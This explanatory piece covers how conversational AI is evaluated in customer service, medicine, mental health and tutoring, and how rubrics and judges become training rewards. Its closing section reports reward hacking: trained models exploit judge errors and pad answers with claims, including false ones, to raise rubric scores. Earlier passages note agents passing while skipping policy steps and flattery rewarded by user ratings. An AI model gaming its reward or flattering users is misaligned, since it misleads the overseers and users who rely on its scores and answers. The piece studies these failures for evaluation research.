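Each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that makes the right change but leaves out a figure scores 0. The instructions describe the customer as "in debt and sad today", but the agent earns no points for sympathy.

An agent can pass without giving good service. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip this step and still pass.

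#### Succeeding every time

An airline needs an agent that works for every customer, so the benchmark also measures consistency. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The final result is the average over all tasks. Programming benchmarks often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an agent that succeeds six times out of eight, the two measures move in opposite directions:

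| k | All k attempts succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 21% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks much more reliably than others.

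#### Wrong answer keys

Checking a database removes the need for a rater's judgement, but people still have to write the answer key. The page *τ-bench (airline, original)* on HAL, Princeton's site for evaluating agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. An agent that serves the customer properly may fail these tasks. The benchmark's developers have since corrected many tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports that some invalid tasks remain and that the benchmark's method of combining scores overestimates some models.

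#### Harder versions

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added support for phone problems, where the customer also has tools and the agent has to explain how to use them. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves. The setup tests communication by its result, because a confusing explanation leaves the phone broken.

Sierra's later *𝜏³-Bench* added a bank with 698 internal documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the bank's tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026), and newer models may do better. Sierra also tested spoken conversations, in which one misheard letter in a name can stop the agent from verifying the caller. With background noise and interruptions, voice agents succeeded on 26–38% of tasks, compared with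 about 85% for text agents that reason before replying.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems build a customer-service agent from a company's records and a client's requirements. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents written by experts.

#### Why satisfaction ratings can disagree

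Many companies ask customers to rate a chat when it ends. In another τ-bench task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent should refuse, then offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The table compares the database check with the rating a customer might plausibly give:

| What the agent does | Database check | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
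| Makes the forbidden change cheerfully | Fail | High |
| Refuses, then cancels and rebooks | Pass | Mixed |
| Promises a new booking but never makes it | Fail | High, until the customer reaches the airport |
| Cancels and rebooks, slowly and rudely | Pass | Low |

Training on user ratings would reward the first and third agents, much as users' ratings rewarded GPT-4o for flattery. But the database check can't detect the fourth agent's faults. Sierra found that some models took nine times as long as others with similar accuracy, a difference customers would notice. A company therefore has reason to use both measures, and to rely on the database check to determine whether the agent did its job.

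### Medicine: points for what physicians want to see

Medical conversations seldom produce a result that a program can check, so OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics written by physicians. Each of its 5,000 conversations has its own list of criteria, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The conversations cover seven themes, such as recognizing emergencies, asking for missing information and expressing uncertainty.

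Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show how the scoring works on a reply from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a bleeding joint. The patient has received the missing clotting factor, but their blood pressure is still falling. These are the criteria and the result:

| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points given |
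|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive points available:

(−10 + 7) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −3 / 25 = −0.12

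If the reply had opened by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have scored 17 / 25 = 0.68. That one sentence affects the score so much because two criteria cover the same omission. The physicians who wrote the rubric evidently thought that no amount of detail about treatment could make up for leaving it out.

Ravichandran and colleagues change any reply's negative score to zero. Other researchers follow OpenAI's code, which does this only to a model's average score, so a dangerous reply's negative score also offsets some of the credit for good replies.

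#### How far physicians agree

A language model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. To test this grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Nearly all cases had two physicians, so they agreed about 77.5% of the time. But they answered "met" 77% of the time, and random answers at that rate would match in 64.6% of cases. Kappa is therefore only about 0.36, even though the raters were physicians applying specific criteria. This is close to the 0.39 for crowdworkers rating general helpfulness in HelpSteer2, although the two tasks are very different.

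The model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The comparison uses macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally even though "met" is much more common. Guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. HealthBench's developers describe both kinds of agreement as 55–75%, which seems to refer to macro F1 rather than raw agreement.

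Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the cause of the disagreement. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians split on 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence was unclear and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, so medical uncertainty didn't seem to matter. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or used ambiguous wording. Clearer test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because these categories explained about 3% of the variation in it. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation could come from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

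#### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder test based on clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for medical staff, OpenAI chose 525 tasks from about 15,000, and physicians had written about a third of them to expose the model's weaknesses. The new scoring also penalizes length. Without this penalty, a model could gain points by mentioning everything a rubric might contain. A reply loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about 6 points.

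The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on a test of clinical tasks when used in OpenAI's product for clinicians, and 48.1 on its own. Physicians with internet access and unlimited time scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test, and GPT-5.4 was also the grader, so it may have favoured answers like its own. The physicians trailed the product most in writing and documentation, scoring 32.1 to its 64.1. The gap was much smaller for advice about a patient's care, where they scored 42.7 and the product scored 51.0.

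OpenAI has also had physicians judge replies directly. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those written by other physicians. Using physicians as judges avoids the problem of a model grading itself, though OpenAI still ran the evaluation.

*InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models published in November, dropped the original HealthBench because it no longer separated models well. It kept HealthBench Professional and divided the results by the skill each task required. The table gives the median for the ten models that ranked highest overall, along with the scores of GPT-6 Astra, which led in reasoning:

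| Skill | Median of ten models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 56.3 |

All ten models scored higher on communication than on clinical decisions. The communication tasks may have been easier, but a developer who measured only communication would overrate these models. Scores for safety and ethics varied most, from 21.0 to 62.5.

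### Mental health: when clinicians want different things

In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had clinicians pick out the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health, then tested 20 models on them. Five models tied for first place, with scores between 0.61 and 0.63. Newer models didn't always score higher, as Claude Fable 5 scored 0.59 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 0.62. Three model graders from different companies ranked the 20 models almost identically, so the ranking is repeatable, but this doesn't show that clinicians would rank them the same way.

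In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well clinicians agree. Three psychiatrists first spent a 90-minute session practising together and discussing their differences. They then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, using five-point scales for eight qualities.

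The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. By the usual standard, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 for how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits to 0.30 for active listening. Across all eight qualities, it was 0.27.

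Averaging several raters gives a more reliable score:

ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Here k is the number of raters. With three psychiatrists, the overall figure rises from 0.27 to 0.53. By the same formula, reaching an ICC of 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take nine psychiatrists for the overall figure and 32 for the chatbot's limits.

Despite these low figures, each rating typically differed from the three-person average by only about half a point. ICC is also low when the replies are similar, as replies from four modern chatbots may well be. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for each, and least about replies on ADHD, at 0.46.

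#### Three outlooks

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that they were trying to measure different things. A stable average is only useful if they are measuring the same thing. Expert A mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B asked whether the reply would encourage the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Expert C put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't observe.

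The difference was clearest in ratings of how well the reply stated the chatbot's limits. Expert C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave 163 a 2, so averaging the two ratings would give those 163 replies a 3, a score neither expert gave them.

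This pattern is strong evidence that the two psychiatrists applied different standards. The interviews are weaker evidence, because the experiment with secretly swapped answers showed that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, the study also can't show whether the difference comes from clinical philosophy or personal strictness. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score on its harm scales means more harm or less, so its claim that Expert C saw the most danger in the replies is hard to assess.

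#### Narrower questions, better agreement

Expert A and Expert C disagreed partly because the criterion was ill-defined. A developer could replace it with two separate questions, asking whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the answers. They would still disagree about how many points each should be worth, but that disagreement would then be visible.

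Other studies support the idea that agreement depends on the question:

- *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) asked experts which of several replies based on cognitive behavioural therapy they preferred.
- *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) had clinicians rate how a chatbot handled simulated users who might be suicidal.
- *SAFE-Teen* (2026) had three clinicians decide which safety rules applied to a chatbot's conversation with a teenager, and whether the chatbot had followed them.
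- *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had 50 clinicians choose one of four levels of urgency for written cases, with no chatbot reply to judge.
- *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) had two people label whether a reply advised against a particular treatment.

| Study | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* | Which reply is better? | Kappa near 0 |
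| *VERA-MH Concept Paper* | How good was the handling of risk? | Same rating 36–48% of the time |
| *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage* | How urgent is the case? | Kappa 0.50, same rating 63% of the time |
| *SAFE-Teen* | Which rules apply, and did the chatbot follow them? | Alpha 0.55 |
| *Curbside Chatbots* | What is the reply's stance, out of four? | Alpha 0.61 |
| *Curbside Chatbots* | Does the reply advise against the treatment? | Alpha 0.84 |

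These figures are based on different statistics and materials, so only the general pattern is informative. The two results from *Curbside Chatbots* are the best comparison because the same people labelled the same replies. Agreement on both questions was slightly lower in an earlier round, before the researchers clarified the instructions. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters' disagreements on one safety check all came from two questions of definition, which a clinician later settled in writing.

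A narrow question can miss what matters, though. Raters can agree more easily on whether a reply advises against a treatment than on whether that advice would help this patient. *SAFE-Teen* attributes its raters' disagreement to real differences in clinical judgement about when a rule applies, which a clearer definition might not remove.

Some disagreements between clinicians are too serious to resolve by averaging their ratings. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a later study of the VERA-MH test, counted 229 disagreements between clinicians. In the most common type, which made up 27.5% of the total, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm". An LLM judge doesn't settle such cases. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, an early version of the judge gave "Best Practice" in 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% for clinicians, and never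 used the worst rating, which clinicians chose 7% of the time.

### Tutoring: marks for not giving the answer

Early tests of AI tutors measured how closely a reply's wording matched a teacher's. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) explains that this worked poorly because a teacher can give many equally good replies to one student. Researchers have since written criteria based on how people learn.

One criterion for good tutoring is that the student should do the thinking. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025), the report of a research competition on assessing AI tutors, lists not revealing the correct answer directly as one of its principles. *REAT* (2026), a system for teaching mathematics, scores this kind of support from 0, for giving the answer, to 4, for guidance that lets the student make the key step alone. *SafeTutors* (2026) is stricter and also counts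 revealing a key intermediate step as giving away the answer.

Suppose a student solves 3x + 5 = 20 by adding 5 to the right-hand side, and gets 3x = 25. Here are three possible replies, with the marks that the two rubrics would probably give:

| Tutor's reply | *REAT*, support for the student's reasoning | *SafeTutors*, gives away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Subtract 5 and divide by 3, so x = 5." | 0 | Yes |
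| "Subtract 5 from both sides, which gives 3x = 15. What next?" | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| "What do you need to do to both sides to remove the 5?" | 4 | No |

The third reply is best for a student who made a slip, but a student who has already failed five times may need the second, and neither score accounts for this. *TutorCaseBench* criticizes existing benchmarks for using fixed criteria when the right support often depends on the situation. For students with challenging behaviour, it bases the criteria for each case on what teachers did in documented cases.

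Scoring one reply at a time also misses repetition. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) found that optimizing a tutor for a measure of teaching quality made its tutoring worse, and that experts penalized monotony most. A tutor that asks a good guiding question gets full marks, and gets them again for asking much the same question next time. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators instead read whole conversations and rated each against 25 statements about teaching, such as whether the tutor guided the student to the answer.

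#### Liking, using and learning

All of these rubrics describe what the tutor does, so a high score is only indirect evidence that the student learned. Students' ratings aren't an obvious substitute, because a student with homework due tomorrow may prefer a tutor that gives the answers.

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) comes closer by examining students' work. It compares rubric scores for feedback on programming exercises with whether each student used the feedback in their next version and whether they applied it correctly. This can identify feedback that sounds like good teaching but that students ignore. However, a tutor that supplied the corrected line of code could do well on both measures, because students can copy a line without understanding it.

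None of the rubrics above can show whether students learn more from the tutors they like. To find out, a researcher would need to collect students' ratings of their tutors and then test the students on new problems without the tutor.

### One reply in four fields

Suppose someone writes: "The label says 15 mg per kilogram and the syrup has 50 mg per millilitre. How much does a 20 kg child need? I'm terrified of getting it wrong." The chatbot replies: "It's natural to worry, and you were right to check. The dose is 6 mL, because 20 kg × 15 mg/kg = 300 mg, and 300 mg ÷ 50 mg/mL = 6 mL. Use the syringe in the box, stay within the daily limit on the label, and ask a pharmacist if you're still unsure."

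The reply is warm and complete, and it immediately gives the solution. Its score depends on who is asking and which service they are using. (The policy, rubric and scores below are illustrative.)

**Customer service.** The writer is a customer of an online pharmacy. If the pharmacy's policy lets the agent answer from the label, the answer key requires "6 mL" and no change to the database, so the reply scores 1. If the policy requires the agent to open a ticket for a pharmacist, the reply scores 0 because the agent didn't open one.

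**Medicine.** Suppose a parent asks about medicine for a child. A physician's rubric gives a reply 10 points for stating the right dose, 7 for asking what the child has already taken, 5 for mentioning the daily limit and 3 for using plain language. The reply does everything except ask what the child has already taken, so it scores 18 / 25 = 0.72.

**Mental health.** Suppose a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder has asked a chatbot the same question ten times in one night. Another reassuring answer could strengthen the urge to check. Jafari and colleagues had their psychiatrists consider this risk of reinforcing obsessive behaviour, among others. Experts might also disagree about how well the reply states the chatbot's limits. Expert A might give it a 4 because it suggests asking a pharmacist, while Expert C might give it a 2 because it doesn't mention being an AI.

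In the tutoring case, the writer is a nursing student working through a practice question. The reply does the whole calculation, so it scores 0 out of 4 for supporting the student's reasoning, and *SafeTutors* would count it as giving away the answer.

Accuracy and relevance carry over to all four fields. Even a tutor that withholds the answer has to know that it is 6 mL, or it can't tell whether the student is right. The other qualities vary:

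| Quality | Customer service | Medicine | Mental health | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Relevance | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Immediate solution | Good, if policy allows it | Good, especially in an emergency | Can feed a compulsion | Penalized |
| Completeness | Only the required facts count | Good, up to a length limit | Depends on the person | Penalized if it includes the solution |
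| Warmth | Not scored by the database check | Secondary to the advice | Important, but may reassure too much | Good, if it helps the student continue |

Criteria can differ even within one field. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, scores them on brevity and a neutral tone, and gives the lowest mark to assistants that judge a patient's choices. The psychiatrists' scale instead rewarded warmth and compassion. A reply can satisfy both, but training only for neutrality might produce an assistant that Expert B would call cold.

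Questions are useful in all four fields, but the right question differs. The parent needs to say what the child has already taken, and the nursing student needs to work out the first step. The pharmacy's customer may need to confirm an order, and the person with obsessive-compulsive disorder might benefit from being asked how often they have checked tonight. A reward for questions in general, like the one Saleh and colleagues used, would credit all of these questions equally.

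## How can a measure made for one field be checked and used as a reward?

A printer company that wants to train a support chatbot can't reuse a physician's rubric or a tutor's. It has to build its own measure and check it, which takes six steps:

1. Name the outcome. Here it could be that the printer works and the customer doesn't contact support about the same fault within a week.
2. Write criteria that someone can check by reading one conversation, such as "names the step that fixes the fault".
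3. Have at least three support technicians apply the criteria to the same conversations, without conferring.
4. Measure their agreement on each criterion, corrected for chance, and rewrite or split the criteria that divide them.
5. Compare the scores with the outcome, using conversations that played no part in writing the criteria.
6. Try to game the measure before training on it.

For step 5, suppose customers come back after 20% of the conversations that meet a criterion and 40% of those that don't. The criterion then predicts the outcome. If the figures for "apologises for the trouble" are 30% and 31%, the company may still want apologies for their own sake, but they don't predict whether the printer works, even if the technicians agree perfectly about which replies contain one. (These figures are illustrative.)

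For step 6, the company can generate 64 replies to each question, use the measure to select the highest-scoring one (best-of-N selection), and have the technicians compare it with an ordinary reply. A reply that lists every known printer fault would always meet the criterion in step 2. If the technicians don't prefer the high-scoring replies, training on the measure will probably make the chatbot worse.

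### PARADISE: weights from users' ratings

A measure with several parts needs a weight for each part. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed calculating these weights from users' satisfaction. Its example compares two telephone agents that give train times. Agent A checks each detail before moving on, while agent B moves on and lets callers correct mistakes. Agent A completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long, and nobody could say which difference mattered more.

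The PARADISE formula is:

performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here κ measures task success as the chance-corrected agreement between the facts exchanged in the conversation and an answer key. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N puts every quantity on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Linear regression finds the weights α and w that best predict callers' satisfaction ratings.

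The researchers illustrate this with invented data for 16 callers, eight per agent. The number of utterances dropped out of the formula because it rose and fell with the number of repairs. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10 |
| N(κ) | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| N(repairs) | 0.69 | −0.69 |
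| 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs) | −0.44 | 0.44 |

Agent B wins although it completes less of the task, because these callers disliked repairs so much. (With so few callers, the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.)

Suppose the same agents took orders for a pharmacy, where a wrong order matters far more than a tedious call. If the weights were 0.9 for task success and 0.2 for repairs, agent A would score 0.08 and agent B −0.08, which reverses the ranking even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

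Walker and colleagues warn against assuming that weights from one agent or task apply to another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a test on three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train times. Weights fitted on one system predicted satisfaction much better when applied to the train times system than to the voice dialling system. The method also couldn't distinguish between groups of users.

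The 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* reports that researchers now use PARADISE mainly as a point of comparison, because modern chatbots are too complex for it. A chatbot that answers open questions has no short list of facts to exchange, so there is no answer key for calculating κ.

### SPUR: criteria from labelled conversations

PARADISE calculates weights, but somebody still has to choose what to count. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to find the criteria as well. Their method, SPUR, which they developed largely at Microsoft, starts from conversations labelled satisfied or dissatisfied:

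1. GPT-4 reads each conversation with its label and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. It condenses these reasons, 100 at a time, into ten criteria for satisfaction and ten for dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, it decides whether each criterion applies and, if so, rates its likely effect on the user from 1 to 10. The final score is the satisfaction total minus the dissatisfaction total.

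The researchers applied SPUR to Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general chatbot, where the labels came from users' thumbs, and to three public research datasets. One of these, MWOZ, contains conversations about travel bookings. Of the 20 criteria for MWOZ, 14 didn't appear in the Copilot rubric. These are some of the differences:

| | Bing Copilot | MWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | Have a long conversation on varied topics | Confirm a booking with a positive expression |
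| Satisfied users | Share personal details | End with a polite goodbye and no complaints |
| Dissatisfied users | Get no images or links when they expect them | Have several failed bookings |
| Dissatisfied users | Get a long, complex answer | Have to compromise because of limited availability |

Using each dataset's own rubric instead of Copilot's raised the predictions' F1 score by 21% for MWOZ and by 9–10% for the other two datasets. Missed cases and false alarms both lower F1.

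These criteria predict satisfaction but may not be good rewards. A traveller may be unhappy because every cheap hotel is full, which isn't the chatbot's fault. A chatbot trained to avoid signs of unhappiness could learn to hide the bad news. Most of the criteria also describe what the user does, so the developer would need a real or simulated user to react to a new reply before scoring it.

SPUR's labels can be one-sided too. During a week of Copilot use, Lin and colleagues found that users gave relatively more praise through thumbs and more complaints in their messages. SPUR also wasn't designed for users who are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) added a neutral class by treating SPUR scores near zero as neutral, and most of SPUR's results were weaker than in the original study.

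### When can an LLM judge stand in for experts?

The technicians can label a few hundred conversations, but training needs a score for every reply, so the company will probably use an LLM judge. It then has to check whether the judge is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue that a fixed standard such as 80% accuracy is a poor guide, because human raters don't agree perfectly with each other either. Their test instead compares the judge with each rater in turn.

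Suppose three physicians each label the same 100 replies. The test sets one physician aside and checks, for each reply, whether the judge or that physician better matches the other two. Ties count for both. Say the judge does at least as well on 80 replies and the physician on 85, a difference of 0.05. The test allows the judge a margin, ε, because it is cheaper. The recommended margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The test statistic is:

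(0.05 − ε) / (standard deviation / √100)

In this example the standard deviation is 0.59. With ε = 0.2 the statistic is −2.5, so the judge beats this physician. With ε = 0.1 it is −0.8, which isn't low enough for the judge to win. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for multiple comparisons. The margin ε is largest for experts because they cost the most, so a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the physicians it replaces. A company with more at stake could choose a smaller margin.

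Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. They tested six models, now several generations old, on ten datasets and found that whether a model succeeded depended on the question. In one dataset, experts had rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four other qualities, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A company should therefore test its judge on each criterion separately.

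The original test needs the same raters to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the human panel's agreement is 0.40, its disagreement is 0.60, so the mixed panel's agreement must stay above 0.34.

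In experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. High agreement among humans didn't guarantee that a judge would pass. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but replacing one human label with a judge's lowered it to 0.61 or less.

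A judge that answers at random can pass the test if the human labels are mostly noise. In simulations this happened only when agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by following the majority and ignoring a minority with different views. If the judge needs to represent every group, Omar and colleagues suggest testing it separately within each one.

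A company that tries many prompts also risks choosing one that passed by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to grading students' answers in economics and medicine. For 90 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 42% of all combinations did. With more than 50 combinations per criterion, it would be sensible to retest the chosen one on new answers.

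### Separate rewards for separate faults

Once a measure has passed these checks, the developer can use its parts as separate rewards. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this with a small model that wrote paragraph-length answers from supplied passages. Raters marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each type of fault and applied its scores where the faults occurred.

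In one example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model replies that it takes longer, which is wrong, and then correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. The rewards are:

| Part of the answer | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 |
| Second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | – | +0.8 |
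| Whole answer | – | – | +0.3 | +0.3 |

A single preference score of −0.35 for the same answer wouldn't show which sentence was wrong.

Raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained on overall preferences in 30.5% of comparisons, preferred the other model's answers in 24.5%, and judged the rest ties. The gain is modest, but the other model had been trained on exactly this kind of overall judgement. Marking faults took about six minutes per question, no longer than comparing answers, and raters agreed with each other more.

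The researchers also removed one reward at a time. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer because the model copied from the passages. Without the accuracy reward, the model stopped using the passages and made things up. Each reward limited the problems caused by optimizing the others, so removing one made the model worse in a predictable direction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each new task needs its own list of faults, which takes considerable manual work.

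### Rubrics as rewards

Developers have since reduced this work by having language models write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones. For each prompt, a model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items based on a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then checked the answers of the model in training against the rubric. One version of the reward, much like a HealthBench score, is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

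Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a specified mistake 0.9. Suppose the printer rubric has one criterion of each kind, namely naming the right step (essential), saying where to find the menu (important), being friendly (optional), and not telling the customer to replace the printer (avoiding a mistake). The curt and correct reply meets every criterion except friendliness and scores 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90. The polite and evasive reply is friendly and avoids the mistake, but meets neither of the other criteria, so it scores 1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41.

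In another version, the judge reads the rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, compared with training on a judge's overall score without a rubric, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
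|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

When a reference answer was available both with and without the rubric, the rubric raised the score from 31.7% to 35.9%, a relative gain of 13%. Without one, the gain was 34%. Rubrics written by a model that had a reference answer did about as well as those written by physicians.

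HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is harder to explain this way, but it is much smaller.

Rubrics can also supplement rewards for tasks with checkable answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which a mixture of the two kinds of reward did better than either alone.

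### How models exploit a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, then had a panel of three leading models check the judges' verdicts.

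Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit, and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

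New credits are likely to include many errors even without exploitation, because a judge's random mistakes appear among them. The rise during training is better evidence of exploitation. It also means that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, which the alternative annotator test measures, doesn't guarantee its accuracy on answers from a model trained to score well with it. A developer therefore needs to repeat the check during training.

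Both judges mistakenly credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated claims as stated, and accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Splitting a compound criterion into two should help with the first mistake.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed while training was working and stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

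#### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers with those from before training. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, changed as follows:

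| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding faults or on checking that claims were true. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this rubric exploitation and points out that a model can satisfy a safety criterion by adding a stock disclaimer.

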